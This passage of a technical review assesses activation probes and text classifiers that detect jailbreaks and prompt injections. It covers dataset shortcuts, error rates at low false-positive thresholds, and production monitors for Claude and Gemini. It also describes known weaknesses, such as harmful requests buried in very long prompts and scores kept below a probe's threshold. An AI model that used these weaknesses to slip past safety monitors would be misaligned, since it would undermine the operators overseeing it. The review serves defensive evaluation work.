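*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports a similar drop for a method that scores harmfulness from a model's attention patterns. The method's AUROC was about 0.98 in cross-validation, but on the worst of nine unfamiliar domains it averaged 0.60 over 40 random choices of attention heads.

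### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's explanation is that a probe can use signs of where a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for those eleven the source determines the label.

The published dataset sizes show how well a classifier could do using only the dataset each prompt came from. If it scored each prompt by its dataset's share of malicious prompts, its AUROC on this benchmark would be 0.97, higher than the 0.912 the real probe achieved on unfamiliar datasets. Labelling every prompt with its dataset's more common class would be right 90% of the time. The real probe must also have learned something about attacks, because it scored 0.996 in cross-validation and did well on some datasets it had never seen. Still, a cross-validation score in the high nineties is weak evidence on a benchmark like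 this.

The Enron emails are a possible example of this shortcut. The probe was 99.2% accurate on new Enron emails when its training data included others, but it wrongly flagged 17% of Enron emails as attacks when Fomin held them all out of training. Most of the remaining emails in the training data came from two collections of injection attacks, so the probe had probably learned to associate the email format with attacks.

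Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from, using Llama's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt.

This shows that the information is available, but not that the attack probe uses it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at an early layer separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, so it had mostly learned to tell topics apart. A probe at a middle layer detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933 on plain harmful requests.

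Fomin also measured how much each autoencoder feature depends on single datasets. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 3%. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama, and 22 of 50 were in Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 30% to 70% raises the share of shortcuts in Llama from 14% to 56%.

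Comparing how often a feature is active on malicious and benign prompts would catch only some of the shortcuts. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like good signs of an attack. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

However, deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin takes this to mean that other features compensate for the deleted ones and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

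### Seven remedies that didn't close the gap

To keep the probe from relying on any signs of the source, Fomin erased the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely by dataset. Detection of email injections in the LLMail dataset rose by 21 points, and detection of InjecAgent's injections fell by 34.

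Erasing the source probably hurt because information about the source overlaps with information about the attack. The 16 directions accounted for 9.2% of the attack probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Some overlap is almost inevitable in this benchmark because some attacks come from only one source. Injections in tool responses, for example, appear only in InjecAgent, so a direction that identifies InjecAgent also identifies that kind of attack.

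The other six remedies changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points:

- training the probe against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset (+0.4, but with unstable results)
- giving small datasets more weight, by two different formulas (−1.0 and −0.5)
- giving each category of attack equal weight (−0.8)
- balancing malicious and benign prompts (between −0.1 and 0)
- setting the 22 shortcut features in Gemma to zero (+0.7)

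Fomin didn't try every setting, so a better version of one of these might work. Collecting benign and malicious prompts in the same formats would address the cause more directly, but none of the seven experiments tested this.

### The best layer and token depend on the dataset

The layer and token position matter much more on unfamiliar datasets than in cross-validation. This table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's probes on datasets they weren't trained on. "Request" means the last token of the user's message, and "template" means the last token of the template after it. BIPIA consists mostly of injections in emails, code and tables.

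| Held-out dataset | Layer 31, request | Layer 31, template | Layer 27, request | Layer 19, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 91% | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 43% | 65% | 45% | 46% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 79% | 86% | 80% | 81% |
| LLMail (injections) | 71% | 29% | 84% | 58% |
| BIPIA (injections) | 63% | 63% | 60% | 7% |
| InjecAgent (injections) | 99% | 95% | 100% | 89% |
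| All 17, weighted by size | 82% | 79% | 82% | 72% |

Harmful requests and jailbreaks were easier to detect at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group by whether the model refuses, which may make requests it is about to refuse easier to detect. Email injections in LLMail were much easier to detect at the end of the user's message.

An operator can't tell from familiar data which layer will suit the next attack, but choosing the layer using the test data will overestimate how well the detector works. Fomin's comparison of models has a mild form of this bias, because it uses the layer and position with the best held-out accuracy for each model. The true gaps may therefore be slightly larger than the published ones.

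The accuracies in the table use a threshold of 0.5 on the probe's estimated probability, and some of the low figures come from this threshold rather than from the probe ranking prompts poorly. The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA to 0.73 for a mixed dataset of jailbreaks and injections.

### Comparison with Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard

Text classifiers also face unfamiliar prompts, and a fair comparison with the probe requires equal false-positive rates. Fomin therefore compared the probe with three alternatives, each time setting its threshold to match the alternative's false-positive rate on the five benign datasets. One alternative, Prompt Guard 2, is a small text classifier that Meta trained to detect jailbreaks and injections. The third asks Llama-3.1-8B whether a prompt is safe. The table gives the detection rates. Each probe was tested on a dataset left out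 of its training data.

| Method | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Injections in tool responses | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | **48.5%** | **37.3%** | – | **100.0%** |
| Probe | 0.4% | **45.8%** | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | **97.4%** | 28.9% | 27.4% | – | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | **55.6%** | **60.4%** | 87.9% | **54.1%** |
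| Llama as judge | 4.4% | **85.8%** | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | **62.7%** | **64.9%** | **94.5%** | **63.4%** |

Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard have no results for tool responses because their input formats can't represent the descriptions of the tools.

At a false-positive rate of 3%, the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and indirect injections as Llama Guard. Llama Guard was far better at detecting plain harmful requests, the task Meta trained it for. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe and nearly twice as many indirect injections. Fomin's summary is therefore wrong at this lower rate to place the probe ahead of every alternative on indirect injections. The lower rate may be more relevant for a service with mostly benign users.

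Prompt Guard 2 scored perfectly on password extraction, but it may have detected a shared instruction rather than the attacks. Every prompt in that category begins with the same instruction never to reveal a password, and none of the benchmark's benign prompts include it. The comparison also favors the probe, because it was trained on the benchmark's other datasets, some of which contain similar attacks.

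Other tests confirm that text classifiers can do very badly on new data. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), which combines several injection benchmarks, two versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of the attacks at their default thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no method caught more than 12.5% of the attacks. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the injection classifier from the LLM Guard toolkit caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% when the benign prompts contained attack-like wording. Therefore, if a probe does worse on new datasets, that is not by itself a reason to prefer a text filter.

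Using Llama Guard and the probe together may work better than choosing one. Llama Guard caught nearly all the plain harmful requests and the probe caught most of the injections, so together they would catch more attacks than either alone, but some or all of their false positives would also add up.

### Directions computed without training

Fomin's main results are all for trained probes, and a plain difference of means might behave differently. Unlike logistic regression, it can't put extra weight on small details that happen to separate the training data. But it would still reflect differences between the sources of the prompts.

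The closest test in Fomin's study uses the Mahalanobis distances to the malicious and benign averages, a method closely related to the covariance-corrected difference of means. Its accuracy on held-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression.

| Held-out dataset | Logistic regression | Distance to averages |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 38.2% |
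| WildJailbreak | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| LLMail | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| BIPIA | 63.1% | 32.0% |
| Enron (benign) | 82.6% | 92.7% |

The two methods were about equally accurate on WildJailbreak but differed widely on injections in emails and documents. Fomin concludes that detecting such injections requires a trained boundary. Part of the difference may instead come from the threshold, because the distance method also flagged fewer prompts in all five benign datasets. A lower threshold would have caught more injections but raised more false alarms. Fomin gives no AUROC for the distance method, so it isn't clear how much of the difference would remain at a lower threshold.

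*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) has more encouraging results for directions. For the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, it computes a jailbreak direction from each of three datasets and uses these directions to correct the activations of attacked prompts. Replacing one dataset's direction with another's changed the attacks' success rate by at most 1.7 points. However, the attacks in all three datasets paired generated images with typed text, so this shared format could explain much of the agreement. The experiment also measured whether the directions stopped attacks, which doesn't show how well they would separate attacks from benign prompts.

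Neither study holds out whole datasets to test an uncorrected difference of means as a detector. The experiment would take little compute on Fomin's benchmark, since each round needs only two averages.

### Twenty attacks on five newer models

After their review, Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences on up to 11 models under uniform conditions, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout. None of the defences uses a concept direction. The closest is GradSafe, which relies on the model's gradients.

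GradSafe only slightly reduced attack success, which averaged 38.3% without it and 36.8% with it across the five open models. On matched prompts the reduction was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.2. The models' performance on harmless tasks also changed little, which suggests that GradSafe rarely flagged anything. Its threshold may not have suited these models, and the same may be true of Zhang and colleagues' tests. PrimeGuard, which assesses a request's risk before deciding how to answer, reduced attack success on the same five models from 37.9% to 6.9%.

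The estimate for GradSafe is also noisy. In 9.5% of the matched cases, a response that had been safe without GradSafe was harmful with it. A filter that only blocks prompts shouldn't cause this, so something else must have differed between the runs.

Hong and colleagues also found that small choices in a test can change attack success rates by more than most defences do. One attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which helper model wrote its prompts. When an automatic grader scored the same saved answers to that attack, its estimate of the success rate changed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it was given the original request or the disguised version. Attack success rates from separate papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attack and the model have the same names.

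### Noticing that an attack is new

If detectors do worse on unfamiliar attacks, an operator would like to know when one arrives. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose a monitor that examines a series of attack prompts rather than each one separately. For every known attack $k$, it computes how far a new prompt's activation lies from that attack's average, using Mahalanobis distance, and compares this with $n_k$ stored examples:

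$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of stored examples at least as far away}}{n_k + 1}$$

A small $p_k$ means the prompt would be unusual for attack $k$. For each known attack, the monitor averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts, then takes the lowest of these averages. It raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

When the prompts come from attack $k$, the values of $p_k$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of $-\log p_k$ is about 1. If an unfamiliar attack typically gives $p_k = 0.05$ even for the most similar known attack, the average is about 3. Using the lowest average across the known attacks prevents a known attack from raising an alarm merely because it differs from the others.

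This monitor detected 45.8% of the unseen attack sources, and a version that uses the whole history of prompts detected 64.8%. Qian and colleagues also added each monitor to an existing detector, MTK or Prompt Guard 2. The combinations intercepted an additional 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The method assumes that the prompts in the series are attacks and that at least a dozen in a row come from the same source. A service would first have to separate suspicious users or prompts from ordinary traffic, and an attacker who needs only one successful prompt may succeed before the method raises an alarm.

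## False positives

Nearly all the prompts that reach a public chat service are harmless, so a detector can catch most attacks and still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1 in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 95% of the attacks. It then raises 950 true alarms, and flagging just 0.1% of the harmless requests would produce more false alarms than that.

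| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

With $\pi$ for the share of requests that are adversarial, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{f}$$

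Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% hardly changes this ratio, because it adds only 50 true alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 8,991 false alarms. If only 1 request in 100,000 were adversarial, the detector would raise about 105 false alarms for every attack it caught, even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

How much false positives matter depends on what the service does with a flagged prompt. Refusing 9,990 legitimate requests in a million may be unacceptable, but sending them to a second, slower check may be fine.

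### What an AUROC leaves open

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that adversarial and benign scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, and that their averages lie $\delta$ standard deviations apart. With $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \Phi(\delta - z_f)$$

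where $z_f$ is the number of standard deviations between the benign average and the threshold. It is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to $\delta = 3.29$, so the detection rate is $\Phi(0.96)$, or 83%, at the higher rate and $\Phi(0.20)$, or 58%, at the lower one.

| AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
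| 0.912 | 34% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.996 | 92% | 75% |

The top and bottom rows use the AUROCs that Fomin measured for one probe on held-out datasets and in cross-validation. The 8.4-point difference in AUROC corresponds to a 58-point difference in detection rate.

Benign and adversarial scores may differ in spread, and the same AUROC can then correspond to very different detection rates at a low false-positive rate. For normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate is 85% if adversarial scores have twice the standard deviation of benign ones, and 16% if benign scores have twice the standard deviation of adversarial ones. The second case is quite plausible, because benign prompts cover every subject while the prompts from one attack often share a template. In an extreme case, 1% of benign prompts score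 above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack. The AUROC is still 0.99, but the detector finds no attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

What matters, then, is which harmless prompts get the highest scores. Ordinary questions from a general instruction set are unlikely to be among them.

### Harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for harmless prompts that probes misclassify as malicious. They tested probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the probes were support vector machines that read the last token's activation at the final layer. They trained each probe on one benign collection, Alpaca, and one malicious collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate.

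The researchers then applied the probes to three collections left out of training. The table gives the share of prompts flagged in three of the models. Dolly is a set of general instructions, so every flag there is a false positive.

| Model | Malicious training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
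| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Across all seven models, the probes flagged between 4.8% and 20.8% of the harmless Dolly prompts and at most 43.4% of the harmful ones. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because a probe that generally scored harmful prompts higher would flag them more often than harmless ones at any threshold.

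Differences in grammar between the datasets probably explain much of the failure. The malicious training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe could separate its training data by treating questions as malicious. It would then miss AdvBench's commands and flag some of Dolly's many plain questions.

These probes also had unusually narrow training data. The probe that Fomin trained on many more collections flagged 91% of AdvBench, none of which was in its training data. Probes can therefore avoid the collapse, but many published detectors are trained on only one or two collections of each class.

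For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive Bayes classifier that doesn't use the language model. It counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in malicious and in benign training prompts, and uses these counts to classify new prompts. On new prompts from the training collections, its accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00, and mostly above 0.95. So a probe's high accuracy on the same test is little evidence that it has learned to detect more than word choice, although this doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words.

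### Making bread instead of bombs

The researchers then tested the effect of form more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious prompts and a set of benign prompts, then tested the probes on the rewritten prompts. Finally, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewritten prompts to change their form as well.

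On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe passed 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts, but 96.0% after paraphrasing. The table gives the corresponding false-positive rates for probes that used Alpaca as the benign collection.

| Model | AdvBench, rewritten | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, rewritten | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
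| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes evidently responded more to the form of the prompts than to the harm. The exact rates are harder to interpret, because some of the rewritten prompts are barely English and few users would send them. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The paraphrases may also share a style that happens to resemble the benign training data.

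Changing the probe didn't solve the problem. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23–30% of the rewritten prompts correctly. Probes at the first, middle and last layers all did badly on unseen AdvBench prompts, and so did probes on base models, which have had no safety training. All these probes learned from the same kinds of contrast. No experiment included rewritten prompts in the benign training set, although that would be the most direct way to remove the shortcut.

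The chat models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections. The models can therefore identify harmful prompts in cases where the probes can't. However, the test didn't include the rewritten prompts, so it isn't clear whether the models would have classified those correctly.

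Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound harmful. The probes flagged 40–80% of them. The paper doesn't break this range down by model or training set, but even 40% would be very poor.

All of these detectors are trained classifiers, so a plain difference of means might do better or worse. The closest evidence is from Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector, which wrongly flagged at most 21.5% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. That is lower than 40–80%, but the prompts were different.

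### JBShield on harmless role-play

JBShield's harm condition should prevent this kind of error. To test it, Zhang and colleagues took 850 AutoDAN jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role-play, and replaced the harmful content with harmless content, so a perfect detector would flag none of them.

| Model | Prompts flagged, out of 850 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 692 | 81% |
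| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 686 | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23 | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57 | 7% |

Performance on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B fell considerably more than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they say it "slightly declined." If 1% of a service's million requests were harmless role-play of this kind, a detector on either model would wrongly flag about 8,100 of those 10,000 requests.

The published counts divide all 850 prompts into those that met both conditions and those that met only the jailbreak condition. Every prompt therefore seems to have met the jailbreak condition, so only the harm condition could prevent false positives. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, it failed to do so for four out of five prompts, possibly because the harm threshold separates Alpaca's instructions from plain harmful requests, and neither group contains much role-play. A long story may move the activation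 away from the Alpaca average in a direction that partly resembles the harm direction.

The main results, with benign prompts only from Alpaca, gave no warning of this, since Vicuna-13B did best there.

### Why accuracy and F1 don't fix the rate

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for the main test but no false-positive rates. They used equal numbers of jailbreak and benign prompts, so F1 depends on the two error rates as follows:

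$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{d + f + 1}$$

Three of the 45 main results have an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.86, which could mean a false-positive rate of about 11% or about 30%, depending on what "accuracy" means. If it means the detection rate, then $d = 0.84$ and the formula gives $f \approx 0.11$. If it means the share of all prompts classified correctly, then $(d + 1 - f)/2 = 0.84$, and combining this with the formula gives $d = 0.98$ and $f = 0.30$.

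Neither meaning fits all of the published figures, but the detection rate gives plausible results for the other methods. With that meaning, the perplexity filter's GCG and Zulu figures imply a false-positive rate of 4–5% on every model, and a filter with a fixed threshold should have a steady rate. Nearly all of Llama Guard's figures then imply a rate close to zero.

On Mistral-7B, JBShield has a higher F1 than Llama Guard on in-the-wild prompts (0.86 against 0.81) because the test had as many attacks as harmless prompts. The comparison changes when attacks are rare, even on the more favourable reading that JBShield's false-positive rate is 11%. In a million requests containing 1,000 attacks, JBShield would then catch 840 attacks and raise over 100,000 false alarms, while Llama Guard would catch 680 and raise far fewer.

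Higher scores also leave the false-positive rate uncertain. JBShield has an accuracy and F1 of 0.99 each for several attacks, but because these figures are rounded, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 2.5%. At the top of that range, a service would get about 25,000 false alarms per million requests.

### A refusal rate from real traffic

The best public figures from a working service come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. A linear probe on Claude's activations flags suspicious exchanges and sends them to a separate classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier,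 and the full system would have refused 0.05% of traffic.

The system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of these were presumably real attacks, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of requests it wrongly flagged. The result may not carry over to a general jailbreak detector, because the system covers a narrow subject that most users never mention and because it reads the model's answers as well as the prompts.

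The probe reduced the computation needed from 27.8% of the previous generation's to 3.5%, but it is not the reason for the low refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for an earlier system, which used large collections of benign text to limit false positives. Their own table, however, gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036–0.038% for two newer systems that have no probe.

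The low refusal rate doesn't seem to have come from letting attacks through. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

### Keeping a token-by-token probe quiet

This probe gives a score at every token while the model writes, so a long answer has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 100 passages in an answer had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, 1% of answers would do so. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training to prevent this. With $z_t$ for the probe's raw score at token $t$, they first average it over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm:

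$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Training then weights the error at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so the highest scores count most. Suppose a harmless exchange has averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three points. The exponential weights give the false alarm at the third point 99% of the weight, instead of the third it would get with equal weights, and this raises the training penalty for the exchange from 0.74 to 2.10. In a harmful exchange that starts innocently, the low scores at the start get almost no weight, so training doesn't push the probe to raise an alarm before anything harmful appears.

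Both changes helped the probe stop more attacks at a fixed refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did at the same WildChat refusal rate. A threshold that suits general chat can therefore be too strict for harmless requests from chemists and biologists.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

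When a second check reviews every alarm, the first can have a false-positive rate that would be unacceptable if it were used alone. Suppose a probe that takes little compute flags 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. A stronger classifier then examines only the flagged requests, and confirms the flag for 97% of those attacks and 1% of those harmless requests.

| Stage | Attacks | Harmless requests |
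|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 980 | 49,950 |
| Flagged by both | 951 | 500 |

The detection rate is still 95%, but the false-positive rate is 0.05%, and about two-thirds of the final alarms are correct. The stronger classifier reads only 5% of the traffic. Anthropic's system similarly escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, or about 0.9% of the escalated exchanges.

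The saving is large because a probe takes very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

The reduction in false alarms depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Suppose the stronger classifier, used alone, would flag 1% of harmless requests, or 9,990. If these were spread evenly over the traffic, the probe would also flag only 500 of them. But if both checks misclassify the same unusual prompts, the probe could flag all 9,990, and it would save computation without preventing any false alarms.

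There is some evidence that a probe and a text classifier do make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers agreed with each other. They therefore combine the two scores for the escalated exchanges:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the final score is −0.7, so a strongly negative score from the classifier can outweigh a mildly suspicious one from the probe. However, the agreement was measured on attempted jailbreaks, and harmless prompts may behave differently.

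The stronger classifier checks only the prompts that the probe flags, so it can't catch an attack that the probe misses. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, and an attacker who can keep the probe's score below it avoids the classifier.

### Security questions and very long prompts

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about which harmless prompts are wrongly flagged. It tests probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini, but the error rates come from fixed test sets, built partly from user traffic, rather than from live use.

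The first four columns of figures are false-positive rates. The last is the share of attacks missed when a harmful request was placed in a very long prompt full of code.

| Detector | Ordinary coding requests | Harmless security questions | Long harmless prompts | Harmless security conversations | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
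| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% |

The selected probe flagged security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, and the gap was even larger for Gemini itself. The rates for security questions and conversations are rough because, judging by the percentages, the test sets had only about 149 questions and 61 conversations. The true rate for conversations, measured at 11.5%, could easily be from 6% to 22%.

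Long prompts lead one linear probe to miss attacks and the other to produce false positives. The first averages over the whole prompt, and the long prompts have more than 900,000 tokens on average, so a short harmful request has little effect on the result. The second uses the highest moving average, which finds nearly all the attacks, but every stretch of harmless code is another chance for a false positive. The selected probe is a compromise that passes each activation through a small network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest.

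Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. The weights apply to rates rather than to numbers of prompts, so if 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. Under Youden's $J$, which gives the rates equal weight, it counts as much as 999. False alarms on harmless security questions get one twenty-fifth the weight of those on ordinary traffic. That is a choice about which users to inconvenience, and a company that sells to security researchers might choose differently.

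They also combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty is wide. Unlike Anthropic's system, this one flags the highest-scoring prompts without a second check, so any harmless prompts among them remain false positives.

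### A minimal set of benign tests

These results suggest five kinds of harmless prompt that a detector should face before anyone relies on it:

- a large random sample of the service's own traffic, separate from the prompts used to set the threshold
- questions and commands from collections that played no part in training, which would also expose a detector that models only benign prompts and flags whatever is unfamiliar
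- prompts that sound alarming or come close to a forbidden subject, such as XSTest's safe half and questions from security or chemistry professionals
- harmless requests in the form of each known attack, including role-play, Base64 and Zulu
- long documents and conversations, along with web pages and tool responses that contain legitimate instructions if the detector also looks for prompt injections

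The sample of ordinary traffic has to be much larger than the others. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 prompts with no false alarms, and measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about a third takes roughly 40,000. JBShield's main test had at most 820 benign prompts, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could have been as high as 0.37%. For the other four kinds, a couple of hundred prompts each are enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 80%.

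Evaluations should report the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless request, at the same threshold that produced the detection rate. An operator can then weight the rates by each kind's share of the service's harmless traffic. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, 9% of harmless role-play and 40% of alarming but harmless questions. If role-play makes up 1% of harmless traffic and alarming questions make up 0.1%, the overall false-positive rate is 0.23%, and more than half of the false alarms come from those two kinds of request.
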